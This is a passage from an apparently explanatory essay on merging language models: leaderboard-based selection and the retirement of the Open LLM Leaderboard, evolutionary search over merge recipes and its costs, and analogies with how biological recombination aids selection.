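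The sample looks unrepresentative. Each merge had a 0.4 probability of using SLERP, so about 44 of the 110 should have used it. Instead, 61 did, and a count that high would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. Some DARE-TIES merges are therefore probably missing. If those merges failed or nobody bothered to score them, DARE-TIES did worse than the comparison shows.

A few models were also reused often as parents. In mergekit, a recipe names one model as its base, which for SLERP is one of the two parents. Five models were the base in 47 of the 110 recipes. The most common, StrangeMerges_32-7B-slerp, was the base in 14 and is itself a merge, judging by its name. Three of the other four have "Experiment24" or "Experiment26" in their names, so they are probably related to each other. Merging related models like these would combine few changes that they didn't already share.

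The oddest result concerns TruthfulQA. Offspring that did well on it tended to do worse on the other tests, especially GPT4All and, to a lesser degree, AGIEval. This affects how well selection on an average can work. For two scores x and y with standard deviations σx and σy and correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

Var[(x + y)/2] = ¼(σx² + σy² + 2ρσxσy)

A negative ρ makes this smaller, so the offspring differ less in their averages than in their separate scores, and choosing the one with the best average gains less. A breeder who selects on the average may also lose one ability while gaining another, without noticing.

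The parents came from the top 20, so their averages were nearly equal. If two models have the same average over six tests and one scores five points higher on TruthfulQA, it must score five points lower on the other five tests combined. Choosing parents from a narrow band of averages therefore creates a trade-off between TruthfulQA and the other tests, even if none exists among models in general. The offspring may have inherited this trade-off, so it does not show that truthfulness conflicts with general ability.

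### How far scores are inherited

Selection by score works only if scores are heritable, which Tamura and colleagues tested as part of their work on predicting a model's performance before anyone runs the benchmarks. Their simplest method, lineage averaging, predicts that a new model u will do as well as the average of the models it descends from:

ŝ(u) = (1/n) Σ s(v), summed over its n parents or other close ancestors v

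The correlation between predicted and actual scores on the leaderboard's second version was 0.523 across all kinds of models. It was 0.367 within the Qwen2.5-7B family, where every model has the same size and the same ultimate ancestor. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in scores that ancestry accounts for, about 27% across all models and 13% within the family.

The higher correlation overstates how closely a merged model's score could be expected to follow its parents' scores. A 70-billion-parameter model usually beats a 7-billion one, and its offspring usually beat the smaller model's offspring, so part of the correlation reflects size and base model. People merging models nearly always chose parents within one family, where those differences disappear. But the within-family correlation comes from only 18 test models. If each counts as one observation, its 95%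 confidence interval runs from about −0.12 to 0.71, which is consistent with both no inheritance and strong inheritance. The correlation across all kinds of models comes from 200 test models and is much more precise, with an interval of about 0.41 to 0.62.

Breeders are more interested in the slope than in the correlation. If parents score S points above the population average, their offspring score on average

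R = bS, where b = r × σ_offspring / σ_parents

Here r is the correlation, and the two σ's are the spreads of the offspring's scores and the parents' averages. If the spreads are equal, b equals r, and parents chosen because they score 10 points above their family's average would have offspring about 4 points above it. The average of two parents usually varies less than a single model's score, which would make b somewhat larger than r. The offspring may still not inherit most of the parents' advantage, either because it didn't survive the merge or because it was partly luck.

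Inheritance also differed between benchmarks. In the Qwen family, lineage averaging had a correlation of 0.612 on MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, and 0.433 on GPQA, which asks expert-level science questions. The correlation was only 0.175 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions such as including a given keyword. Tamura and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and merging change instruction-following a lot but leave specialised knowledge mostly intact. Hugging Face reported in 2024 that few models did better than random guessing on MuSR. If that was still true of many Qwen models, the MuSR correlation may reflect inherited biases, such as a tendency to choose the first answer offered, rather than reasoning ability.

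The study didn't separate merges from fine-tunes, so it can't show whether merges inherit their parents' scores more reliably. It does support the weaker claim that leaderboard scores were inherited to some degree, at least where parents differed widely. A more elaborate method that combined ancestry with patterns in how models answered particular questions raised the correlation within the Qwen family to 0.719, but hobbyists looking at the ranking had only the parents' scores.

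### New tests in June 2024

By the spring of 2024 the six benchmarks had become less useful for telling models apart. The best models had reached human-level scores on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and questions from GSM8K and TruthfulQA had appeared in training sets. MMLU also contained errors, and the scoring of GSM8K treated a colon as the end of the answer, which penalised wordy models. Hugging Face replaced all six benchmarks in June 2024. Its *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* preserves the first version's results. It has about 7,260 entries and was last updated on 25 June.

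MuSR, GPQA and IFEval were among the new tests. The others were MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU with ten answer options instead of four, the most difficult problems from a set of competition mathematics called MATH, and BBH, a group of 23 reasoning tasks. Hugging Face also changed how the average worked. It rescaled each score s so that random guessing, which earns c points, counts as zero:

s′ = 100 × (s − c) / (100 − c)

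Hugging Face illustrated the effect with two imaginary models. Model A scores 0 on an open-ended test and 52 on a test with two answer options, while model B scores 10 and 40. A has the higher raw average, 26 to 25. Guessing would score about 50 on the second test, so on the new scale A's 52 becomes 4 and B's 40 becomes 0. The new averages are 2 for A and 5 for B, so B ranks higher.

The change showed how much a measure of fitness can depend on details of the test. Some models with high GSM8K scores got almost nothing on the new mathematics problems, while others that had scored zero on GSM8K because of the colon rule did reasonably well. Anyone who had rejected those models as parents because of their low scores had been selecting partly for how models punctuated their answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that most of the new benchmarks give no credit for answering "I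 don't know", so choosing parents by these scores would not favour models that admit ignorance.

Hugging Face also changed how it decided which models to test first. It had evaluated more than 7,500 models and found that the community made little use of many of them. Some of the highest-ranked models had gone through more than 20 successive rounds of fine-tuning or merging. Hugging Face replaced the first-come queue with a system in which registered users voted on which submissions to test first. It gave priority to models on a "maintainer's choice" list, compiled from suggestions by the community and its own staff. The first top ten under the new rules contained only models from companies, led by Alibaba's Qwen2-72B-Instruct. Hugging Face had started with the models on its own list, so this ranking doesn't show how merges compared.

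Scoring errors persisted in the second version. tairc's *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions in February 2025 after finding that its software had rejected correct answers to the MATH problems because of their formatting. The average on that benchmark rose by 4.66 points, which adds less than 0.8 points to an average over six tests, yet some models moved more than 200 places. Scores were so close together that small scoring errors could change which models looked like good parents for a merge.

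### Retirement and what followed

The leaderboard closed to new submissions on 13 March 2025. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the maintainers closed it because the tests had become obsolete. Models were getting better at extended reasoning and at carrying out multi-step tasks as agents, and the six benchmarks measured neither. The next day, burtenshaw described the leaderboard as retired in a post on Hugging Face. The *OpenEvals* page of Hugging Face's evaluation team now lists the project as archived, with over 11,000 models evaluated since 2023.

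Some hobbyists lost both a goal and a free testing service. One of them, Quazim0t0, thanked the team for the incentive to make better models, recalled reaching 112th place, and asked for a good way to test models privately. Another, replying to burtenshaw, was angry that independent developers no longer had anywhere to compare their models with those of the big companies.

The alternatives burtenshaw recommended were poor substitutes for this purpose. OpenVLM ranks models that process images, RewardBench ranks models that grade other models' answers, and GAIA tests agents. Chatbot Arena ranks general chat models, but its scores come from people using each model, so a new merge can't get a score within hours of its creation.

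Little evidence exists on what steers community merging in 2026, and most of it is anecdotal. Hugging Face now encourages people to build their own leaderboards, and some of these cover hobbyists' models, though on a smaller scale than the Open LLM Leaderboard did. In *Is it just me*, BigHuggyD asked whether one such leaderboard had been abandoned. Its owner replied that he was waiting for a new base model whose fine-tunes would be worth testing. He had no time to test hundreds of models but would gladly try any that someone recommended. A model therefore needs a recommendation before it gets a score there, rather than gaining attention through a high score as it did under the old system.

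People who want to merge models and select them by score can still run the benchmarks themselves, at their own expense. The automated search tools in mergekit score each candidate recipe on a test the user chooses.

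## Evolutionary search for merge recipes

A recipe search keeps the parent models fixed, tries many merge settings and scores each resulting model, whereas AutoMerger drew new parents for every merge and left the settings unchanged. The best-known version comes from *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing et al., 2024). Sakana AI, the Tokyo company where the team works, released the method in March 2024, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published an expanded paper in January 2025. The researchers had first tried to merge Japanese and mathematical models by hand and failed to find a good recipe (Sakana AI, 2024).

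### Searching over weights and densities

Akiba and colleagues search in two spaces. In parameter space, they vary how much each parent contributes to the merged weights. In data-flow space, they keep the weights fixed and vary the path that data takes through the parents' layers.

Merging in parameter space uses DARE-TIES, which takes a weight and a density (the fraction of the task vector to keep) for each parent. Both can differ from layer to layer. Mistral-7B, the base model in the main experiment, has 32 blocks plus input and output embeddings, so a full recipe for three parents contains 34 × 3 × 2 = 204 numbers.

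Trying every combination is impractical, since even six numbers with ten possible values each make a million recipes. Gradient descent is awkward too, because accuracy jumps when an individual answer changes from wrong to right. CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) avoids both problems because it needs only a score for each recipe it tries and uses those scores to generate the next ones.

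The algorithm keeps a cloud of probability over possible recipes, with a centre m, an overall width σ and a shape C. In each generation it draws λ candidates from the cloud:

xₖ = m + σzₖ, with zₖ drawn from a normal distribution with covariance C

The program merges a model for each candidate recipe, scores it and ranks the results. CMA-ES then moves the centre to a weighted average of the best few recipes:

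m ← Σ wᵢx₍ᵢ₎, where x₍ᵢ₎ is the candidate ranked i

CMA-ES also reshapes its sampling distribution so that steps like the recent successful ones become more likely. The step size σ grows if the centre of the distribution keeps moving in one direction and shrinks if successive moves cancel out.

Suppose a recipe has one weight for a Japanese parent and one for a maths parent, and the best candidates tend to have both weights high. The cloud of candidates starts round and stretches along the diagonal on which the two weights rise and fall together. Later candidates vary mostly in how strongly they apply both parents, and less in the balance between them. CMA-ES estimates such relationships from the scores alone, one for every pair of numbers in the recipe. The covariance matrix C has 21 separate entries for six numbers and 20,910 for 204.

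That may be why Akiba and colleagues saw no notable improvement when they gave different groups of layers their own settings. They attributed this result to limited data. The parameter-space model they reported uses one weight and one density per parent for the whole network, six numbers in all.

### Searching over the path through the layers

The data-flow search automates the frankenmerge. In principle, each step of the path could go to any layer of any parent or be skipped. With two 32-layer parents and 60 steps, that gives 65⁶⁰ possible paths, a number with 109 digits. Early trials showed that repeating or shuffling layers often damaged the merged model.

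To restrict the choice, the researchers lined up all the layers of parent A in their original order, followed by all those of parent B, and repeated this sequence three times. The search can only include or skip each of the resulting 64 × 3 = 192 slots. The 2¹⁹² combinations are still far too many to list, but CMA-ES can search them by giving each slot a number and including the layer if the number is positive.

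A layer moved to a new position receives input at an unfamiliar scale. The search therefore also evolves a table of scaling factors W, and multiplies the data by Wᵢⱼ whenever it passes from layer i to layer j. The factor stays at 1 between neighbouring layers of the same parent, which prevents W from retuning a parent. The first and last layers always come from parent A. The search starts with settings that favour a path through A alone, because random stacks of layers mostly produce nonsense and waste trials.

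### The Japanese mathematics experiment

The aim was to build a model that solves math word problems in Japanese. All three parent models were fine-tunes of Mistral-7B. Shisa Gamma was a general Japanese model, and WizardMath and Abel were trained on mathematics in English. An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the working was in Japanese.

The team tested on MGSM, a benchmark whose Japanese part translates the first 250 of the 1,319 test problems in GSM8K. They translated the other 1,069 problems and ran the search on those, so the search and test sets did not overlap. They considered searching on GSM8K's training problems but decided against it because open maths models had already trained on them, so scores on those problems did not accurately reflect a candidate's ability.

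Every number in the recipe started at 0.5, with σ at one sixth. The population size followed a standard rule, 4 + ⌊3 ln n⌋ for n numbers, which gives nine candidates per generation when n is six. The search ran for 1,000 trials, or about 111 generations, within the 100 to 150 that Sakana AI mentions. The final model was the one with the highest accuracy on the 1,069 search problems.

The data-flow search ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates. The researchers scored candidates on batches of 200 problems and set aside another 200 to choose the best version. They also combined the two methods by using the finished parameter-space model as a parent in a data-flow search.

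| Model | Size (parameters) | Japanese maths (%) | General Japanese (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma (parent) | 7B | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath (parent) | 7B | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel (parent) | 7B | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| TIES, settings not searched | 7B | 4.4 | 63.7 |
| DARE-TIES, settings not searched | 7B | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Parameter-space search | 7B | 52.0 | 70.5 |
| Data-flow search (Abel and Shisa Gamma) | 10B | 36.4 | 53.2 |
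| Both searches | 10B | 55.2 | 66.2 |

The parameter-space model answered 130 of the 250 problems correctly, against 75 for the best parent. The standard error is about three percentage points, so the 22-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. A second search, which replaced WizardMath with another maths model, Arithmo2, reached 52.4%. Searching for the settings also helped. With the same three parents, DARE-TIES scored 35.2% using settings from a popular guide, 17 points less than with searched settings, and plain TIES scored lower than any parent.

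This case suited merging because each parent lacked an ability that another had. WizardMath scores 83.2 on GSM8K in English, so most of its failures in Japanese had little to do with arithmetic. In examples from a later experiment with larger models, the maths parent sometimes reasoned correctly but wrote in English, and those answers scored zero. A merge that only changed the language of the answers would have raised the score considerably.

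The data-flow results are less certain. The merge of Abel and Shisa Gamma solved 91 problems, 16 more than Abel alone, but Akiba and colleagues tried every pair and order of parents and reported the best score, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Adding the data-flow search to the parameter-space model produced eight more correct answers but made the model larger and slower.

The researchers repeated the experiment with larger parents, two 13-billion-parameter fine-tunes of Llama 2, one Japanese (13.2% on the test) and one mathematical (8.0%). Parameter-space search reached 31.2%. The order of the parents made a large difference in data-flow search, which reached 23.2% with the maths model first and 12.8%, below the Japanese parent, with the Japanese model first. Both searches together reached 34.0%, but only 26.4% without the scaling factors, so much of the benefit depended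 on adjusting the data between layers.

### What the search found, and what it left to chance

The three weights in the winning recipe were nearly equal and added up to almost 2, so the merge amplified the parents' changes instead of averaging them. Shisa Gamma had by far the highest density. Its makers started from a version of Mistral further pretrained on 100 billion tokens (word-pieces) of Japanese text, and DARE tends to damage models with such extensive extra training. Keeping more of that parent's task vector seems to have avoided this problem.

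Akiba and colleagues were surprised that the merged model also improved on general Japanese, which the search had not selected for. Its average over nine tasks was 70.5, compared with 66.1 for Shisa Gamma, and was higher than that of an earlier Japanese model with 70 billion parameters. But mathematics is one of the nine tasks, and its 20.4-point rise accounts for 2.3 of the 4.4 points gained. Reading comprehension rose by 15.6 points, from 73.9 to 89.5. The original Mistral-7B had scored 85.7, so much of that gain looks like the return of an ability that Japanese training had weakened. The score for judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 72.1 to 65.7.

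Another of their experiments suggests that the general improvement was partly accidental. To test whether badly chosen parents would spoil the search, they added up to eight irrelevant ones, such as a Spanish and a biomedical model, and normalised the weights to cope with the larger number. Mathematics scores held up fairly well, at 48.4 with four extra parents and 40.8 with eight. With no extra parents, the normalised version scored 50.0 on mathematics, close to the original 52.0, but its general Japanese average was only 65.9, which was 4.6 points below the original's and slightly below Shisa Gamma's. The two recipes differed little on the fitness measure, which mostly did not test these general abilities.

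The team also fine-tuned each parent on the 1,069 search problems to check whether the gain came from those problems rather than from combining models. The best result was 43.2, from WizardMath, whose general Japanese score fell from 60.1 to 55.9. Merging did better with the same data. The team tried three learning rates and one fixed number of passes through the data, so more careful fine-tuning might have closed some of the gap.

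The researchers also merged Shisa Gamma with the language part of LLaVA-1.6, a model that answers questions about pictures. On 500 questions in Japanese, the score for overlap with reference answers rose from 14.3 to 19.7 with parameter-space search and to 20.4 with both searches. On 50 harder questions about Japanese scenes and objects, it rose from 41.1 to 51.2 with parameter-space search and to 47.6 with both. TIES without any search scored 46.5 on the harder questions, so the advantage of searching was smaller than in mathematics.

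### Evolving recipes and evolving weights

Sakana AI's search evolves merge recipes, which are lists of numbers, although the company describes the method in terms of natural selection, with the fittest models surviving to repopulate the next generation. The program builds every candidate model from the same parents, scores it and discards it. After 111 generations of recipes, the winning model is therefore still a direct merge of Shisa Gamma, WizardMath and Abel.

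In a community lineage, a change that averaging has shrunk to an eighth of its size stays that small in later merges unless another parent also carries it. In a recipe search, the next candidate can restore the change in full because the parents are still intact. But the search can only rearrange what the chosen parents contain. If none of them can do geometry, more generations of recipes are unlikely to produce a model that can. The combined method uses a finished merge as a parent.

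*EvoMerge* (Jiang, 2024) proposes merging pairs of models from a population by SLERP, fine-tuning the offspring briefly with DPO, and starting the next round from those offspring. Merging serves as crossover and fine-tuning as mutation, so the population can acquire changes that none of the original models had. The method chooses parents by roulette-wheel selection, with each model's chance proportional to its score on a random sample of HellaSwag and Winogrande questions.

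Jiang ran this three times, for five or six generations, and compared averages over the leaderboard's six benchmarks:

| Run | Founders | Best founder | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 74.74 | 74.83 |
| 2 | 4 | 74.83 | 74.81 |
| 3 | 4 | 75.28 | 75.29 |

None of these differences means much. The second run was meant to improve GSM8K but ended at 70.05, below its best founder's 73.16 and almost exactly the founders' mean of 70.07. The tables also contain errors. The six scores listed for one founder of the first run average 74.74, not the 72.25 printed above them, and two founders share five of six scores. Jiang presented the paper as a first draft meant to spread an idea, and it offers little evidence of what a longer or better-designed run would do.

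Weak selection may be part of the explanation. If two models score 75 and 73, roulette-wheel selection picks them with nearly equal probabilities, 50.7% and 49.3%. Unless Jiang rescaled the scores, a population of strong, similar models would have drifted almost at random.

*Evolver*, a method from Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models*, leaves out the training and evolves the weights directly. It starts from several fine-tunes of one base model. For each model θᵢ it picks two others at random and adds a scaled copy of the difference between them:

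θᵢ* = θᵢ + F(θᵣ₁ − θᵣ₂)

The base model cancels out, so the difference is one task vector minus another. With F = 0.5, the method adds half of any change found only in the first donor to the offspring and subtracts half of any change found only in the second. For each weight, it then takes the new value with probability Cr and otherwise keeps the parent's. The result replaces its parent if it scores higher on a development set.

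This is a true line of descent, and the replacement rule prevents any member from getting worse on the development set. Du and colleagues tested it mostly on models far smaller than those on the leaderboard, such as RoBERTa and GPT-2. Starting from five emotion classifiers, *Evolver* beat one established merging method, matched another on some tasks, and did better still when combined with existing operators. *Evolver* has to store every model in the population, which would take about 140 gigabytes for ten 7-billion-parameter models, while a population of recipes takes up almost no space.

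Other work changes what the search rewards or how it proposes candidates. CycleQD, a follow-up from Sakana AI, searches for a varied collection of merges instead of a single best one. EvoGM (2026) trains a generator to propose mixing weights, replacing hand-written mutation rules.

### The cost of scoring

Merging a candidate is cheap compared with testing it. Du and colleagues write the total time as roughly

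T ≈ G × N × L × t

for G generations of N candidates, each answering L questions that take time t. Sakana's parameter-space search needed 1,000 × 1,069 answers, more than a million. Mencattini, Minut and colleagues (2025), in *MERGE³*, timed a similar workload on an RTX 4090, a high-end graphics card for home computers. It managed eight models in twelve hours, which puts a full search at 62 days. They suspect that this is why evolved merges were missing from public leaderboards.

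After Sakana's release, mergekit and Optuna Hub, a collection of optimisation tools, both added evolutionary merging. *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini et al., 2025) describes mergekit's version as limited to CMA-ES and a single objective, with every candidate scored on the full dataset. The paper introduces an alternative library, built on mergekit, that offers 19 search algorithms and the option of scoring candidates on a sample of the data.

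One way to save time is to try fewer candidates. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how scores depend on settings. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, it gives competitive merges with far fewer trials, particularly when the search covers only mixing weights. *MERGE³* mainly reduces L, the number of questions, by scoring each candidate on 20 to 100 randomly chosen questions and estimating how it would have done on the rest.

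The estimate uses item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams such as the SAT. It gives each question i a difficulty βᵢ and a list αᵢ of the abilities it calls for, and each model m a list γₘ of the abilities it has. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αᵢ·γₘ + βᵢ))

Mencattini and colleagues fit the question values to published answers from the Open LLM Leaderboard. Each parent then takes the full test once, which gives its abilities. For a merge of two parents they assume that

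γ_merge = λ₁γ₁ + λ₂γ₂

so the candidate's few answers only have to determine λ₁ and λ₂, instead of a whole list of 15 abilities.

The simpler of their two estimators averages the real and predicted scores, weighted by the number of problems each covers. Suppose a candidate gets 9 of 20 sampled problems right, and the fitted model predicts 38% on the other 980. The estimate is then 0.02 × 45 + 0.98 × 38 ≈ 38.1%. Because the prediction gets 98% of the weight, the candidate's own answers affect the estimate mainly through λ₁ and λ₂. The second estimator gives the sampled answers more influence. In a test on six existing merges, both came closer to the true score than earlier estimators or the raw sample average.

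The weak point is the assumption that a merged model's abilities are a mixture of its parents' abilities. Interference between the parents can ruin a merge in ways that no such mixture describes. Mencattini and colleagues reply that they care only about merges that improve on their parents, but a search must still rank the failed merges well enough to reject them.

They repeated the Japanese mathematics experiment with 25 candidates in each of 7 generations:

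| Search | Candidates | Problems per candidate | Time on one RTX 4090 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sakana's model | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62 days | 0.49 |
| *MERGE³* | 175 | 100 | 21 h | 0.42 |
| *MERGE³* | 175 | 50 | 12 h 20 min | 0.38 |
| *MERGE³* | 175 | 30 | 10 h 30 min | 0.38 |
| *MERGE³* | 175 | 20 | 10 h 15 min | 0.34 |

Mencattini and colleagues claim a 50-fold reduction in computation with performance preserved. With 100 problems, the number of answers falls from a million to 17,500. The smaller sample accounts for a factor of 10, and trying fewer candidates accounts for a factor of 5.7. Accuracy falls by 7 points, and by 15 points with 20 problems. It is impossible to say how much of that drop is due to the estimates, because the number of candidates also changed and one of the maths parents was different. Sakana's model may also have had a small advantage, since its search had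 used translations of most of the problems in this test.

Cutting the sample from 100 problems to 20 halves the running time, but cutting it from 30 to 20 saves only a quarter of an hour over the whole search. Each candidate takes about 3.6 minutes with 30 problems and 3.5 with 20, presumably because merging and loading the model take up most of that time.

Small samples can still guide a search when there is a lot to gain. Using 20 questions per language, Mencattini and colleagues merged models for Italian, German, Dutch and English and tested them on translations of ARC, a set of science questions. Accuracy rose from 50% to 69% in Dutch, 61% to 72% in German, 61% to 69% in Italian and 75% to 79% in English. They treated each language as a separate objective and kept every candidate unless another did at least as well in all four languages and better in at least one. This avoids the trade-offs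 that selecting on an average can hide.

To check that such gains came from combining skills, they also merged the Italian model with itself and found that it got worse at mathematics. This is weak evidence, because any weighted average of a model with itself is the same model. The search had almost nothing to select from, so the test could hardly have shown an improvement, whatever caused the gains.

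### When the estimate is wrong

CMA-ES uses scores only to rank candidates. If a sample of questions is too hard and lowers every candidate's score by ten points, the ranking stays the same and the search is unaffected. Scoring errors harm the search when they rank a worse recipe above a better one.

How often this happens depends on how many questions separate the two recipes. If their true accuracies differ by g and exactly one of them is right on a fraction d of all questions, the measured gap over n random questions has a standard deviation of

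√((d − g²) / n)

If two recipes have a true gap of 2 points and differ on 20% of the questions, the measured gap on 1,069 questions has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the worse recipe comes out ahead about 7% of the time. On 100 questions, the standard deviation is 4.5 points and the chance is about a third. On 20 questions, it is 10 points, and the comparison is little better than a coin toss. A search with a small sample can therefore find large improvements early, when recipes differ widely, but it has trouble with fine adjustments later.

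Whether errors accumulate depends on whether the questions change between generations. If each generation is scored on a new sample, a recipe that scored well by luck will probably not do so again, and the errors tend to average out. *MERGE³* draws its sample of 20 or 100 questions once, at the start, and uses it for every generation, so the search drifts towards recipes that suit those questions. Using the fitted abilities reduces the random part of the error, but if the resulting estimates are too high for some kind of merge, they will be too high in every generation.

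Mencattini and colleagues offer a reassuring theorem, but its proof reverses an inequality. The theorem states that if the estimate for each recipe is off by at most ε on average, the best estimated score will on average be within ε of the true best. Suppose 100 recipes are equally good, and each estimate independently has a 10% chance of being ten points too high and is otherwise exact. The average error is one point, but the highest of the 100 estimates is almost certainly ten points too high.

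Scoring the finalists again on questions not used in the search gives an unbiased score for each. *Mergenetic* includes a step that rebuilds the best candidates and tests them on unseen data. At the speed measured on the RTX 4090, testing five finalists on 1,000 problems each would take about seven and a half hours.

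## What recombination can add to selection in theory

Recipe searches have found merges that beat all their parents, but selection among fine-tunes also produces better models over time, so these results don't settle whether a population of models improves faster when its members can merge. Biologists have the same difficulty with sex. An organism that copies itself passes on all the genes that made it successful, while a sexual one passes on only half of its genes, mixed with a mate's. Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016) point out in *Sex as an Algorithm* that nearly all species exchange genes in some form, yet experts still disagree about why this is so advantageous. In their view, every twentieth-century explanation holds only under specific conditions. Model merging meets only some of those conditions.

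### Joining changes from separate lineages

The explanation of what recombination adds to selection that fits merging best is the Fisher-Muller effect, which is also one of the oldest. Ronald Fisher gave it in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* in 1930, and *Some Genetic Aspects of Sex* (Muller, 1932) set it out with a diagram and a rough calculation.

Suppose two useful mutations, A and B, arise in different individuals of an asexual population. The descendants of the two individuals compete, and one group eventually crowds out the other. For any individual to have both mutations, B must occur again among carriers of A. In a sexual population, carriers of A can mate with carriers of B, so both mutations can spread at once.

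Muller estimated the benefit by counting individuals from the first appearance of A until B appears in the same line:

asexual speed / sexual speed ≈ individuals in the favoured line / individuals in the whole population

If the favoured line makes up 5% of the population over that time, about 19 of every 20 useful mutations occur outside it and are lost, so the asexual population evolves at a twentieth of the speed of a sexual one. Muller thought the real difference was larger, since useful mutations in a sexual population hardly interfere with each other. But when useful mutations are so rare that each one takes over before the next appears, the ratio of the two speeds is close to 1 and recombination adds very little.

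Scheuerl and Stelzer (2017), in *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci*, studied rotifers, which are microscopic water animals. They moved populations adapted to two different environments into an environment that combined the two. Fitness rose most when recombination could bring together useful variants of several genes, much as a merge might combine two specialist models for a task that requires the skills of both.

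Open models resemble Muller's crowded population because many people fine-tune the same base model at once, and most of the resulting models have no descendants to inherit what they learned. However, the calculation assumes that B arises by chance, whereas a developer can train for it.

### Interference and the ratchet

Competition between lineages also makes selection less accurate. Hill and Robertson (1966), in *The effect of linkage on limits to artificial selection*, simulated selection on two genes so close together on a chromosome that offspring tended to inherit them together. Each gene had a better and a worse variant, and neither gene affected the other's usefulness. Even so, variation at one gene often made the better variant of the other less likely to take over, and never made it significantly more likely.

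The reason is clearest when B, the better variant of one gene, is rare but strongly favoured. The few chromosomes that carry B multiply until nearly all chromosomes in the population descend from them. Without recombination, A, the better variant of the other gene, survives only if it happened to be on one of those few chromosomes. The effect on A is like temporarily shrinking the population to a handful, and in a small population chance affects which variants survive more than selection does.

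Hill and Robertson start from a standard formula for the probability that a variant takes over when nothing interferes:

u = (1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

A favoured variant's chance of taking over a population depends on the population size N, the variant's advantage s and its starting share p. With Ns = 8 and p = 0.1, the chance is 80%. In one set of simulations without recombination, a strongly favoured second gene cut the effective Ns to 24% of its actual value, which would lower the variant's chance to about one in three.

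A model with one parent starts with all of that parent's weights, so the changes it inherits are completely linked. If most fine-tuners next build on a strong new chat model, a modest improvement in a rival lineage may disappear with that lineage. Merging could save the improvement, but the size of this benefit is uncertain. Hill and Robertson found that recombination affected the total improvement only when the two genes had roughly equal effects. Even in the most sensitive cases, doubling the recombination rate added no more than about 6%.

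Asexual populations can also lose their mutation-free individuals by chance, a process called Muller's ratchet. Suppose only three individuals are still free of harmful mutations, and each leaves a Poisson-distributed number of offspring with a mean of one. The probability that all three leave none is e⁻³, or about 5%. The population then cannot recover a mutation-free genome unless a rare mutation reverses an earlier one, and further harmful mutations accumulate. Sexual populations can recover one more easily because parents with different harmful mutations can have offspring with neither.

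Fine-tuning has a similar effect when training on one skill weakens another. A merge can repair the damage if some other parent has kept the lost skill. Gilestro gives the probability that at least one of N parents still has a rare ability as

ρq + (1 − ρ)(1 − (1 − q)ᴺ)

where q is the probability for a single parent and ρ measures how far the parents tend to keep and lose the same abilities. With q = 0.5 and three parents, the result is 87.5% if their losses are independent and 69% if ρ is 0.5. The recovery of reading comprehension in Sakana AI's Japanese merge may have been a repair of this kind. Still, the ratchet is weaker for models than for microbes. Old versions stay on the server unless someone deletes them, and a developer can go back to one.

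### Combinations that recombination breaks

A mutation's usefulness often depends on which other mutations accompany it. Geneticists call this dependence epistasis, and Muller's calculation leaves it out. Suppose a fine-tune's early layers have changed how they represent dates and its later layers have changed to match. A merge that takes only the early layers from this fine-tune may handle dates worse than either parent. If five changes must stay together and each passes to the offspring independently with probability ½, the offspring inherits all five with probability 1/32.

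Muller accepted that recombination produces useful combinations "among many misfits". But he also credited the geneticist Sewall Wright with the argument that two changes may be worth far more together than the sum of their separate values. Recombination can bring such a pair together before selection has acted on either change alone.

In Gilestro's simulations, the best rate of recombination was lower when traits depended more on each other. Where recombination without screening had lost its benefit, breeding many offspring and keeping the highest scorer restored it. Community merging allows the same screening because people can discard a bad merge and still have its unchanged parents, which is hard to do in nature. Livnat and Papadimitriou reject the idea that sex exists to create excellent combinations, because sex also breaks them up. They note that designers of genetic algorithms, which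 are search programs modelled on sexual evolution, often copy the best individuals unchanged into the next generation to avoid this loss.

In *A mixability theory for the role of sex in evolution*, Livnat, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2008) found in simulations that selection under sex favours gene variants with high mixability, the ability to do well in many combinations. This is partly because sex breaks up good combinations. The Simons Foundation (2010) illustrates mixability with a simulation in which an especially fit pair, A1B1, takes over an asexual population, while the good mixers A2 and B2 take over a sexual one.

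A small made-up example produces the same result. Two genes have three variants each, and the table gives the fitness advantage of every pair in per cent:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
| A2 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| A3 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 5 |

Without recombination, A1B1 wins because it has the highest value. With free recombination, variants keep changing partners, and each one's share x grows according to its average advantage m in the current mix:

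xᵢ ← xᵢ(1 + mᵢ) / (1 + m̄)

where m̄ is the average over the whole population. If all variants start at one third, A2 rises to 33.6% after one generation, A1 stays where it was and A3 falls to 33.0%. B2 gains in the same way, and the population eventually settles on A2B2, with an advantage of 8 instead of the available 10.

That is a poor outcome for anyone who wants the single best model. Livnat and Papadimitriou report a general impression that genetic algorithms do worse in practice than methods that improve one solution by small changes. They explain this by arguing that such searches need an outstanding individual, while sex is better at producing a good population. A leaderboard also rewards outstanding individual models.

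Mixability is more useful when the next partner is unknown. *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* reports that variants that do well in existing combinations are also the most likely to do well in the far more numerous untried ones. By the same reasoning, a fine-tune whose improvements survive merging with many different partners should leave more merged descendants than one whose improvements work only when kept intact.

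### Two skills in two lineages

How much time could merging save? Suppose each round of training gives a model a particular skill with probability p = 0.1, so that a skill takes ten rounds on average. A single lineage that learns arithmetic and then code needs 20 rounds. If two lineages learn one skill each at the same time, the merge has to wait for the slower one. The expected wait is the sum of the two averages minus the expected time to the first success:

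1/p + 1/p − 1/(1 − (1 − p)²) = 10 + 10 − 5.3 ≈ 14.7 rounds

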